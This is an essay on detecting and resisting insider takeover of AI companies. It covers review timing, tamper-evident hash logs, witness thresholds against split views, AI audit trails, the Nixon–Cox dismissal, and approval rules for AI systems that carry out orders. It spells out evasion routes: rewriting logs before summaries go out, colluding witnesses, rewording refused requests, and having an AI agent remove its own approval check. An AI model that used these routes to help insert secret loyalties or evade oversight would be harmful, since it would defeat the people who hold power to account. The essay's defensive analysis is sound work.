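A step is reversible if the earlier state can be restored and someone still has the power to restore it. A board can reinstate a dismissed security chief in an afternoon, provided the company head cannot dismiss the board. Altering a model is reversible while a clean backup survives. Copying a model to a private server is irreversible, as is a killing. Appointing a loyal general falls between these cases, because a court may annul the appointment while his troops keep obeying him.

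General Chun took five months to get from control of South Korea's army to open rule. The last chance to stop him probably came near the start of that period, because after December 1979 hardly anyone else commanded enough troops to remove him. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in Seoul on the night of 3 December 2024, his opponents still had a few hours to act. Soldiers entered the parliament building, but 190 members reached the chamber and voted to lift the decree about two and a half hours after he announced it. If the soldiers had closed the chamber first, the members could have done far less with the same information.

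Slow takeovers resemble protracted diversion. A leader may fill a court with allies one year and the election commission the next, and each change may have a plausible innocent explanation. Opponents have more time to respond, but they also need more time to establish what is happening. The nuclear accountants' method of adding up small losses over a whole period seems useful for this. Comparing the courts with those of five years ago may reveal an alarming change that month-to-month comparisons would miss.

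### A weekly review against a three-day takeover

Suppose the company head needs 72 hours from her first unauthorised access to alter a model, install it throughout the company's systems and destroy the clean backups. An outside auditor reviews the access record every Monday morning. He needs 12 hours to rule out a fault, and the board needs another 12 to suspend her. With these invented times, the auditor must detect the access within 48 hours for the board to suspend her before she finishes.

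If she started at a random moment, a review would fall within the next 48 hours two times in seven. But she knows the schedule, so she starts on Monday afternoon and finishes on Thursday afternoon, and the auditor finds the entries nearly four days too late.

| Arrangement | Longest time to detect | Time to verify | Time to act | Total | Within 72 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly review | 168 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 192 hours | No |
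| Daily review | 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 48 hours | Yes |
| Alert within an hour, but a week's notice for board meetings | 1 hour | 12 hours | 168 hours | 181 hours | No |

Making the auditor's visits unpredictable would improve detection with less work than daily review. If visits were independent and averaged one a week, the chance of a visit in any given 48 hours would be 1 − e^(−2/7), or about 25 per cent. The insider could not lower that chance by choosing when to begin. The IAEA's short-notice random inspections take away a similar advantage from a state.

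The company can also slow her down. If a system outside her control makes every altered model wait ten days before installation, and protects the backups in the meantime, even the weekly review is in time, because its total of 192 hours is shorter than the 240-hour wait. A barrier that can't stop her may therefore still be useful if it delays her long enough for someone else to do so. The delay doesn't help if she can waive it or if nobody acts before it ends.

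### Faster AI research

The time insiders need to finish may also shrink while the reviewers' schedule stays the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

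Suppose an insider would have needed six months of research at the old pace to hide a secret loyalty in a model. A quarterly audit, a month of verification and a month of board proceedings take up to five months, so the reviewers would have finished at least a month before her. At twice the old pace, she needs three months, and the reviewers could be up to two months late. They could also be late at 1.4 times the old pace, when she needs about 4.3 months, but at 1.1 times they would still finish just in time. This assumes that covert work speeds up as much as the measured work, which is uncertain because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Steps that depend on people, such as winning over a minister, may not speed up at all.

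Individual researchers' labour may have sped up much more than overall progress, which also depends on computing power for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tentatively infers from METR's findings that this labour has sped up tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If the estimate is right, a weekly review at such a company has to cover about ten weeks' worth of research labour.

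Outside verification is slow by comparison. METR's team spent 11 weeks on its assessment. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in that time as it used to make in 22 weeks. The team was measuring a trend, not responding to an alarm, so an urgent inquiry could presumably move faster. Reviewers can also use AI to search records, which should speed up detection and perhaps verification. AI will help less when a board has to meet, hear the company head's explanation and decide whether to suspend her.

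## Records that their own administrator cannot quietly rewrite

An auditor who checks the access record promptly still can't learn from it what happened if the administrator rewrote it an hour earlier. Keeping a complete copy at an outside firm guards against this, but the record may hold trade secrets and personal data that the company won't hand over, and a busy system can produce millions of entries a day. The outside firm could also alter its copy, and a board faced with two conflicting records may not know which to believe.

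In a tamper-evident log, the company keeps the record and outsiders keep only a summary, short enough to fit in a text message. Anyone with the summary can later check whether the company has changed or removed any of the entries it covers.

### Five entries and their hashes

A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any text, however long, into a short string of characters called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to a text that produces it, or to find two texts with the same hash.

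In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from its text and the previous entry's hash. Suppose the company head's actions that evening produce five entries, and she then has the administrator edit the third to replace her name with a technician's. The hashes here are invented and shortened to two characters.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:02 Night shift begins | 4f | 4f |
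| 2 | 21:40 Alarm switched off | b2 | b2 |
| 3 | 21:44 Company head opens model files | 9c | 31 |
| 4 | 23:10 Model files saved | e7 | 0d |
| 5 | 23:15 Alarm switched on | 58 | c6 |

The text of entry four is unchanged, but its hash is different because it covers the hash of entry three, and every later hash changes for the same reason. If the administrator edits the text and leaves the old hashes alone, anyone who repeats the calculation will find that entry three no longer matches 9c. A competent administrator therefore recalculates the last three hashes, which takes a fraction of a second. The edited log is then consistent, and nothing in it shows that it was edited.

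An earlier copy of the last hash exposes the edit. An outsider who wrote down "58" that night can ask for the log a month later, repeat the calculation and get "c6" instead. One hash is enough because it depends on every entry before it.

The mismatch proves that somebody changed the log but doesn't show what they changed. If the outsider had kept all five hashes, he could tell that they stop matching at entry three. He would still need a copy of the text to learn whose name used to be there.

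### Keys that the machine destroys

Some machines are out of contact for days, so outsiders cannot collect summaries often. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey designed a log for such machines. Their examples include electronic wallets, which contact a bank only occasionally, and computers run by someone who might want to "rewrite history".

The machine seals each entry with a short code that only someone with a secret key can compute. It shares the first key with a trusted computer elsewhere. After sealing each entry, it hashes the current key to produce the key for the next entry, then erases the old one.

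An attacker who takes over after entry five finds only the key for entry six. Hashing cannot be reversed, so she cannot recover the key for entry three. She can delete that entry but cannot write a replacement with a valid seal. The trusted computer still has the first key and can derive all the others from it, so it can check every seal the next time the machine connects. Cryptographers call this protection forward integrity, or forward security.

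This protection does not cover entries made after the takeover, because the machine then writes whatever the attacker wants. Schneier and Kelsey point out that she might even add entries about a phony attack hours after the real one. Cryptography also cannot stop her from deleting the log. Preventing that takes something physical, such as a paper printout or a disc that nobody can overwrite. They see no need for their method where a machine has a fast, secure and constant connection to the trusted computer, since the machine can send each entry there as it is made.

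Forward security protects better against a hacker than against a company head. It works only if the machine was trustworthy up to some moment and actually erased its old keys. A hacker has to break in at some point, but the company head may have controlled the machine since the day it arrived. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) therefore assume that the log's operator is dishonest from the start. The threats they consider include insiders with high-level access who can subvert the logging system.

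### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

If the operator is dishonest from the start, outsiders have to check the log often, and each check of a hash chain requires a lot of data. To prove that a randomly chosen entry is in a chain of 80 million, the operator has to supply 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead.

In a log of eight entries, the operator hashes each entry and then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs, leaving four, then two, then one. This last hash, called the root, serves as the summary. To prove that entry three is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes: one for entry four, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and should get the root he already holds. Doubling the length of the log adds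 a hash or two to the proof. For the log of 80 million entries, the proof took about 3 kilobytes.

A tree also lets the operator prove that it has only added entries. Suppose the log had four entries last week and has eight today. Last week's root was the hash for the group 1–4. The operator supplies the hash for the group 5–8, and the auditor combines it with last week's root. The result should match today's root. If somebody has edited entry three since last week, the operator cannot supply a hash that produces this match. Some log sizes require a few more hashes, but the auditor never has to read the entries.

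Somebody has to ask for the proofs, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a summary can falsify the entries it covers. As Crosby and Wallach put it, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing". They suggest that auditors could save effort by checking summaries at random, since an operator who tampers regularly would then almost certainly be caught.

Spot checks work less well against a company head planning one large act. If auditors check one summary in ten, an operator who tampers on 30 separate occasions escapes detection about 4 per cent of the time, but one who tampers once escapes 90 per cent of the time. Auditors should therefore check every summary to guard against the company head, which short proofs make practical.

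### If the insider runs the log

If the company head runs the log and outsiders hold its summaries, she can't safely change an old entry, but she can still leave an act out of the log. If the act is never recorded, there is no hash to reveal the omission. An auditor might notice it by comparing the log with another record of the same period, such as a network provider's traffic figures. It is better still to make unrecorded acts ineffective, but this is possible only where someone outside her control can refuse to accept them.

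The administrator can also rewrite recent entries before the next summary goes out. If summaries go out at midnight, an entry made at 21:44 is unprotected for more than two hours. Sending a summary every minute nearly closes this gap, provided the outsiders expect one every minute, even when there are no new entries. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether a summary is late or there was nothing to record.

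More subtly, the log's administrator could create a split view by showing different versions of the log to different people. Suppose the company's servers will install a model only if the log contains an entry for it. She could show the servers a version with the entry and the auditor a version without it. Each version would be consistent and have its own valid summaries, so neither the auditor nor the engineers who run the servers would notice anything wrong.

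Clients and auditors would discover conflicting records if they compared their summaries of the log. Crosby and Wallach suggest that they pass summaries to one another, which engineers call gossip, or that the operator publish each summary where everyone sees the same one. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, machines can also record one another's latest hashes, so that a change to one log contradicts the others. The board can also use the comparison to decide which record to believe. The operator signs every summary with its own key, so two signed summaries that cannot both be true are evidence against the operator, whoever produces them.

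### How many witnesses to require

Gossip is hard to organise when a log's users don't know each other. Sigsum, an open-source log, builds the comparison into the log. Users accept a summary only if enough independent parties, called witnesses, have signed it.

A witness stores the last summary it signed for each log. When the operator submits a new one, the operator must include a proof that the log has only grown since then. If the proof is valid, the witness adds a dated signature and stores the new summary in place of the old. If it fails, the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for such services, requires the witness to refuse to sign and allows it to keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct. Witnesses do not examine the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of device software, where a witness could not tell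 whether the software listed was genuine.

A single honest witness is enough to stop the operator from rewriting what that witness has signed. Ruling out split views takes several witnesses, because the operator could show each version to a different one. Suppose there are seven witnesses and a summary needs five signatures. Two conflicting versions then need ten signatures, so at least three witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. An insider must therefore control at least three witnesses to produce a split view. Three are enough, because each version then needs only two more signatures, and the insider can show one version to two of the four honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining two.

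With *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, a split view takes 2k − n dishonest witnesses, as long as *k* is more than half of *n*. Witnesses can also halt the log by refusing to sign, which takes n − k + 1 of them. For seven witnesses the numbers are:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Refusals needed to halt the log |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
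| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

Niels Möller, who works on Sigsum, has calculated the smallest number of signatures that logs with up to ten witnesses can safely require, assuming dishonest witnesses may try either attack. For seven witnesses, the number is five. A log with fewer than four witnesses cannot tolerate any dishonest ones.

Requiring all seven signatures prevents a split view unless the insider controls every witness, but it also lets any one witness halt the log, through malice or a power cut. Anyone worried about a company head should prefer a visible halt to an invisible split view, which is a reason to require six signatures or all seven. If innocent halts were frequent, though, everyone might learn to ignore them. The company also has to decide whether engineers can keep working with the models while the log is down. If they can, the head needs only one cooperative witness to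 halt the log for an evening and keep that evening's work off the record.

These calculations assume that the witnesses are independent. In January 2025 Rasmus Dahlberg suggested that users of a Sigsum log require signatures from 8 of 15 witnesses. Möller replied that an attacker who controlled the log and just one witness could then produce a split view, but he still thought the policy was a reasonable start. The witnesses were all devices of the same kind, and the easiest way to attack them was probably through their software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one.

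Transparency.dev reports that separate custodians hold 15 witness devices, but acknowledges that a single team, TrustFabric, is the "reputational unit" behind the network. Seven witnesses that all depend on the company head for their income would be little better than one. Independent operators are starting to appear. For example, IPng Networks offers public witnesses as a courtesy.

An auditor can also require more signatures than ordinary users do, a distinction Dahlberg drew in his answer to Möller. Suppose the company's servers accept five signatures out of seven but the auditor insists on all seven. The versions that the servers and the auditor accept must then share at least 5 + 7 − 7 = 5 signers, so three friendly witnesses are no longer enough to deceive the auditor. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* acknowledges that people who monitor a log may need more signatures than its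 users, but does not specify how they would get them.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of tamper-evident logs protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches that the server's cryptographic key belongs to the bank's web address. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and in general any of them can vouch for any address. A dishonest or hacked authority could therefore give an impostor a certificate for the bank's address without the bank knowing.

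Certificate Transparency makes such certificates public. The authority submits each certificate to several logs, and *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) points out that these use the kind of hash tree Crosby and Wallach described. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time. The server sends these promises to the browser with the certificate. Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that anyone may read the logs, so the bank can look for certificates it never requested.

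Browsers address omissions from the logs by refusing certificates that come without evidence of logging. An authority can still issue one in secret, but an impostor can do little with it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, say such refusals effectively force authorities to log everything they issue. According to DigiCert, a large authority, Google's rules for Chrome also directly required authorities to log all new certificates for public websites by 15 June 2026.

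The arrangement works because browser makers don't answer to the authorities. A company head is harder to bind this way, since she can usually change what her own servers accept. Someone else would have to impose the rule, such as a customer who refused any model whose fingerprint was missing from a public log.

Someone also has to watch the logs' operators. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a system that checks almost in real time whether logs contain the certificates they should, whether their trees are consistent and whether they are available at least 99 per cent of the time. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling the results and aim to respond within 24 hours.

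The signed promises are a weakness, because a browser may accept a certificate before it is in any log. Sigsum makes no such promises and tells users to wait for proof that the entry is in the log. In Certificate Transparency the delay has at least become short, usually one minute for the newer type of log (Schanck, 2026, *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*). Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates and also runs logs, decided to close its logs of the older type (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

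Even a public log doesn't help a victim who doesn't read it. In 2023 it emerged that someone had intercepted connections to jabber.ru, a messaging service, using certificates that were correctly logged, so users' software accepted them. Only someone checking the logs for certificates that the service had never requested could have detected the interception there. When people do read the logs, a certificate issuer can face severe consequences, as Symantec did when browsers stopped trusting its certificates.

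### Accurate records of false statements

*Transparency Logs*, an article by Transparency.dev, separates checks on a log's operator from checks on the entries, and warns that people often do some of the checks and believe they have done them all. Suppose the company head has the administrator enter a false description, "routine maintenance", at 21:44. Seven honest witnesses will still sign the summary, and the entry will stay in the log unchanged for years.

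The entry is still of some use to an investigator. It commits the administrator to a story before she knows what else he will find, and she cannot replace it with a better one later. A false entry that contradicts the building's door records damages her more than no entry would.

An authorised change is harder to question. If the company head has the right to alter a model, the log will show a proper request and approval, perhaps with her own name on it. Nobody can tell from the hashes whether an update is routine or gives the model a secret loyalty.

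In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose recording decisions along with technical steps. Their audit trail covers who approved a change, which requirements they waived and why, and what tests they relied on. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which version was running and who authorised any emergency fixes, but in many companies this information is scattered across configuration files and email threads.

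An auditor can check a recorded reason. If the company head wrote that he skipped a safety test because a customer needed the model by Friday, the auditor can ask the customer whether that was true.

### What AI audit trails cost

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a log they built for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. Each entry includes the action the agent proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, and what the agent ran and changed. The recorder chains the entries, builds a hash tree for every hundred, and posts a 32-byte summary of each batch to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain and no single operator can easily rewrite.

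Recording an event took about 48 millionths of a second, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Posting summaries for 100,000 events in batches of a hundred would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or nearly $6,900 on Ethereum itself. If the agent takes one action a second, the earliest entries in each batch would be unprotected for up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten would cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheap network to about $23.

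Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the last entry because no later entry depended on it, but the batch trees detected them. Neither the chain nor the trees detected a split view, since both versions were consistent, but comparison with the posted summaries detected it every time. The designers chose these simulated attacks themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform against a determined insider who knows it.

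An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and nobody can tell from the log that an event is missing from within a batch. An operator can also delay posting a summary, so somebody has to check that summaries appear on schedule. If the entries disappear and no one else has a copy, the blockchain proves only that they once existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest having agents act only through protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. They have not built this, and it would make bypassing the recorder harder but not impossible.

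*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI, a prototype that addresses a much shorter gap. An AI system may act on a decision before the record of it reaches the disk, and a crash at that moment destroys the evidence. The prototype therefore gives whoever made the request a signed receipt that states whether the record is safely stored. The holder can later challenge the operator to produce the matching entry.

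In Beshane's tests, receipts that didn't wait for the disk took about 0.14 milliseconds, and the system handled about 27,000 requests a second. Waiting for the disk took 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 240 a second. That would be a serious burden for a chatbot with thousands of users at once, but not for a log of the few people who open a model's files each day. These results replace an earlier paper's performance claims, which the released prototype did not reproduce.

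RuntimeGuard-AI has no outside witnesses, so whoever controls the signing key can drop entries before the system seals them into a batch, or keep two versions of the log. Beshane acknowledges this and leaves publishing summaries to future work. Sealing a batch of 100,000 entries took 97 milliseconds, so an AI company could easily produce summaries every minute. It would probably have more trouble finding seven witnesses that its head could not influence.

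## Making the insider act in the open

Independent witnesses for a log are hard to find, but some safeguards don't need a log. They work because the insider can get round them only by asking, ordering, dismissing or announcing something in front of other people.

A company might require the head of security to give a second signature before anyone alters a model. This rule cannot stop a company head who is able to replace him, but she has to dismiss him first, and the whole company will know within hours that he has gone.

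An overt act is one that other people can see and recognise as a departure from the rules. Editing a file alone at night is not overt, because nobody sees it. Dismissing the head of security is not overt either if the insider replaces managers every month, because people see the dismissal but don't think it unusual.

Lawyers use the phrase "overt act" differently. To convict someone of conspiracy, American prosecutors often have to prove an overt act, which can be any step a conspirator took to carry out the plan. Buying a ladder may be enough, even if the shop assistant suspected nothing. For treason, the US Constitution requires two witnesses to the same overt act, unless the accused confesses in open court.

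An overt act leaves witnesses who will remember it even if the company deletes every file. For example, a disputed request for unlogged accounts at a US labour agency became public through a person rather than a log. Anyone whose help the insider needs can also refuse. Afterwards, she cannot blame a technician for acting without her knowledge, and the directors cannot say that they never heard about it. Her opponents all learn of the act at the same time, which makes it easier for them to act together.

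How much of this happens depends on who sees the act. If she dismisses a junior engineer who then signs a confidentiality agreement, the only witnesses may be a few frightened colleagues.

### The Saturday Night Massacre

In October 1973 Richard Nixon could override most of the safeguards around the American presidency, but he could not directly dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Cox was investigating Nixon over a break-in at Democratic Party offices and the White House's attempt to cover it up. Judge Gerhard Gesell explained in *Nader v. Bork* (1973) that the attorney general had appointed Cox and that Cox did not serve at the president's pleasure. A Justice Department regulation, negotiated with the Senate, allowed his removal only for "extraordinary improprieties". Nixon could, however, order the attorney general to remove Cox, and could dismiss an attorney general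 who refused.

Cox wanted nine recordings of Nixon's conversations, and an appeals court had ordered their release. Nixon instead offered a summary that one senator would check against the tapes. On Friday 19 October he wrote to the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, telling him to order Cox to stop seeking tapes through the courts. William Ruckelshaus, then Richardson's deputy, recalls in *Remembering Watergate* (2009) that Richardson read the letter to Cox over the telephone but said he was not giving the order.

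On Saturday Cox told a press conference about the order and said he would go back to court. Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, then telephoned Richardson and told him to fire Cox. Richardson went to the White House and resigned. Ruckelshaus received the same order by telephone and also refused. Most accounts say Ruckelshaus resigned, although Gesell wrote that he had been discharged. The solicitor general, Robert Bork, was next in line, and he sent Cox a letter dismissing him "as instructed by the President".

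Ruckelshaus believed he owed the president a loyalty that outweighed most other duties, but the Los Angeles Times quotes him in *'Saturday Night Massacre'* (2017) as saying that in this case "the line was bright and the decision was simple". He and Richardson had both told the Senate they supported Cox's appointment. Gesell held that the commitments to the Senate had no legal effect, but they probably made it harder for either man to comply quietly.

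In another Los Angeles Times article, *Watergate's Saturday Night Massacre gets more interesting with age* (2013), Ruckelshaus says that the department's chain of command stopped at Bork. Although he and Richardson had refused, they urged Bork to comply if his conscience allowed it, because they were worried about the stability of the government.

Nixon lost his two most senior law officers in one day over the order. Members of Congress filed 21 resolutions calling for his impeachment, according to TPT's *Nixon fired special Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox* (2011), and the impeachment process began ten days after the dismissal. Bork abolished the regulation that had protected Cox, but less than three weeks later he restored it, almost word for word, for a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. The new version added that Nixon could not have Jaworski dismissed for extraordinary improprieties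 unless he determined that specified congressional leaders agreed. On 14 November Gesell ruled that Cox's dismissal had been illegal and called the brief abolition of the regulation "simply a ruse".

The need to act openly had not deterred Nixon, though. Earlier that week Ruckelshaus had assured Richardson that Nixon would never fire Cox, because the American people wouldn't tolerate it. He was right about the public's reaction, but he later concluded that Nixon went ahead because the tapes were so incriminating that a public outcry seemed better than handing them over.

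The outcry alone did not remove Nixon, who stayed in office for more than nine months afterward. In July 1974, as the ABA Journal recounts in *October 20, 1973*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not withhold the recordings as privileged, and he announced his resignation on 8 August. The dismissal had helped start the impeachment process, but Congress also needed evidence, which the tapes provided despite an unexplained gap in one of them.

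### Private suspicion and public fact

By the summer of 1973 Ruckelshaus had privately concluded that Nixon was heavily involved in the cover-up, and many others suspected it. On 20 October they all saw the same act by the president.

This matters because resisting a leader is a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if enough others do. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, uses this idea to explain why some rulers respect their citizens' rights. He argues that limits on rulers last only if rulers have an interest in observing them. Citizens can create that interest by resisting together, but their different situations make it hard to agree on when to resist. A clear rule helps them agree, and *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists publicly established and sufficiently clear limits as the first condition for a self-enforcing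 constitution.

People may agree on the rule and still not know who else has seen the leader break it. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe argues that coordination requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

A board of seven directors shows the difference this makes. Five of them must object in order to suspend the company head, and each faces these invented payoffs:

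| The director's choice | At least four others object | Fewer than four others object |
|---|---|---|
| Object | +4 | −8 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

If too few colleagues object, the company head survives and takes revenge on those who did. If *p* is the chance that enough others object, objecting is worthwhile on average only when 4*p* > 8(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two-thirds.

Suppose an engineer tells each of seven directors, separately and in confidence, that the company head has secretly altered a model. Each director thinks any given colleague has a 50 per cent chance of knowing. Even if everyone who knew would object, each director would see only a 34 per cent chance that at least four of the other six would object. So all seven stay silent, although they all know what she did.

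It doesn't help much if each director then learns that the other six know but thinks they are still unsure about one another. He expects them to make the same calculation and stay silent, so he stays silent too.

Now suppose she dismisses the head of security in front of the full board, breaking the board's rules. Every director sees this and sees that the others do too. If they expect one another to object, each gains 4 by objecting. But a director who expects the others to stay silent should still do the same, so a public breach makes resistance possible but doesn't guarantee it.

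A rule made beforehand can help directors predict what their colleagues will do. The company's charter might state that dismissing the head of security without the board's consent is grounds for suspension. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue that a legal order depends on a recognised institution that labels conduct, for example as punishable or not. People who share those labels don't have to guess what the others will regard as a violation.

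An alert about the company head should go to all seven directors on one visible list, so that each director can see that it was sent to the others. Chwe points out that an ordinary email copy shows who else received the message, whereas a blind copy hides them.

Real directors will not reason through endless layers of who knows what others know. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience* (2026) proposes that people track a few layers and treat publicly witnessed events as common knowledge. Participants in its two studies drew this kind of inference from public events.

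### Helpers who can refuse

The people who carry out a leader's orders also have a coordination problem. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) model a ruler who chooses a policy and administrators, such as soldiers and police, who decide how much effort to put into it. If the policy is illegal, an administrator's expected penalty is the chance that the ruler loses power, times the chance that someone then holds the administrator to account, times the size of the penalty, which rises with the administrator's own effort.

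The ruler is less likely to fall if everyone works hard, so each administrator's risk of punishment depends on how hard the others work. For example, the ruler might have a 10 per cent chance of falling if everyone cooperates and a 60 per cent chance if everyone works slowly. If half of the administrators face punishment after a fall, each one's risk is 5 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. Cooperating is therefore safer when more of the others cooperate. A ruler who expects reluctance may prefer a legal policy that the administrators carry out well to an illegal one that they carry out badly.

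The earlier calculation about five helpers assumed that refusals are independent, which is therefore unlikely. It also assumed that one refusal would defeat the act, but Nixon needed only one of three men to say yes. If each had an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, all three would have refused only one time in eight. The chance of at least one refusal would still have been even, because Nixon would have stopped asking if the first man agreed.

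A leader can improve these odds by choosing staff for loyalty. If each of the three independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing instead of 50 per cent, all three would refuse only once in a thousand times. Nixon did not screen his staff carefully enough for loyalty. Ruckelshaus had criticised the White House's handling of Watergate in a speech that June, yet Haig offered him the deputy's post in August without asking what he thought of the charges.

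An outside body can make such screening harder if it has a say in appointments. The Senate confirmed Richardson only after he had agreed to appoint Cox as special prosecutor. Similarly, a company's board could ask a candidate for head of security which orders he would refuse.

### Pretexts and small steps

An insider can also make a forbidden step look ordinary. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that defenders of democracy are prepared for obvious threats, such as violent takeovers, but often disagree about steps that look legal. Nixon's offer of a summary could seem like a reasonable compromise, and Richardson himself tried to persuade Cox to accept it.

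*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government proposing a reform that voters can't be sure is an ordinary policy change rather than a step towards authoritarian rule. In *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Grillo, Luo and colleagues explain that voters in this model tolerate reforms up to a certain size, so a secret autocrat can propose the same reform as an honest politician with strong views. Even voters who firmly oppose authoritarianism may then support the autocrat. A survey experiment in Poland supported the model's predictions.

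Democratic justifications seem to help such a leader less than real uncertainty does. In *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, Bor and Mazepus (2026) described a power grab by a political party to about 5,000 people in the United States and Poland. Some also read that the party was carrying out the will of the majority or protecting democracy from its opponents. In the United States, these justifications had little effect, and many people could not remember them. In Poland, where the researchers made sure people paid attention, support rose slightly among the party's own supporters.

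A rule that does not depend on motives is harder to evade with a pretext. For example, a company could require the full board's consent to dismiss the head of security, whatever the stated reason. The regulation protecting Cox allowed only one reason for removing him, and Bork admitted that this reason did not apply. Gesell could therefore rule on the dismissal without deciding what Nixon had intended.

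Clear rules also help with false alarms. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Miller in which a rival who hopes to replace the leader is tempted to raise the alarm without good reason. If the public is very ready to mobilise, the rival does this so often that the leader has more reason to attempt a real power grab. So the person who reports a breach should preferably not be someone who would replace the company head.

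Small steps can avoid creating a public event. Chwe gives the example of bread in Egypt, where the price of a loaf stayed the same for decades. When President Anwar Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. The government later made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice the change in their own loaf but could not tell how many others had noticed.

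A company head could weaken a security team in the same way by leaving one vacancy unfilled each quarter. The board can make her act openly by setting a minimum, say eight people, and requiring her to ask before going below it. But she can then cut a team of twelve to eight without anyone objecting, so the minimum works best if the board sets it close to the number the team needs.

### Violations that supporters applaud

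Making an insider act in the open does little good if the people whose reaction matters approve of the violation. In Zhu's data on leaders who overstayed their terms, the most flagrant methods never failed. North Korea removed its nuclear seals in front of inspectors and still kept its plutonium.

Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Svolik in which voters with strong views on policy tolerate election manipulation by a leader who will deliver the policies they want. Such voters become more common as a country polarises. Bor and Mazepus likewise found that people in both countries they studied were more tolerant of a power grab by their own party.

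Publicity may even strengthen a popular leader, because support can become common knowledge too. An official who is considering refusing an order sees the cheering crowd and concludes that few colleagues will join him. In a company, the crowd might be investors and employees whose shares rise whenever the chief executive pushes a product past the safety team. A board that depends on those investors may see exactly what she is doing and decide not to object.

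### When AI systems carry out the orders

An insider who can give orders to AI systems may not need willing people. Forethought imagines a popular president who announces that AI systems will replace staff throughout the executive branch and will put his directives first. Officials resign and the media protest, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it. In 1973 each refusal left Nixon looking for someone else to sign a letter, but resignations help this president because he wants the officials gone.

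Replacing the staff with AI systems is itself an overt act, and it may be the last one that opponents see in time. Suppose an illegal order used to need fifty people, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one would do so was 64 per cent. If AI systems do all the work and only one such person has to approve it, the chance falls to 2 per cent.

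Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse requests to get around security or insert secret loyalties. But copies of the same model are likely to respond alike, so fifty copies provide much less protection than fifty people. The company head can also reword a refused request and try again, and her attempts remain private unless the system reports them to somebody else.

A rule requiring approval from a named person would restore some of the protection that the insider's old dependence on staff provided, because a witness could again refuse and could not later claim ignorance. But to match the fifty people, a single approver would have to be about 32 times as likely as each of them was to refuse or report the order. Three approvers who must all sign, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing, would give about the same protection.

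The approvers also need time to understand what they are signing. Someone who receives 500 requests in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. The company should reserve named approval for a few important orders, such as changing whom the AI systems obey.

The company head must also be unable to do what Nixon did and go from one approver to the next until somebody agrees. The board could appoint the approvers itself and have the system report every refusal to all the directors. It could also require a week's delay before a new approver's signature takes effect, to give the directors time to ask what happened to the previous approver.

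None of this helps if only company policy requires the signature. The AI systems have to reject unsigned orders, and the company head must not be able to change that check herself. If she can tell an AI agent to remove it overnight, she no longer has to ask, persuade or dismiss anyone.

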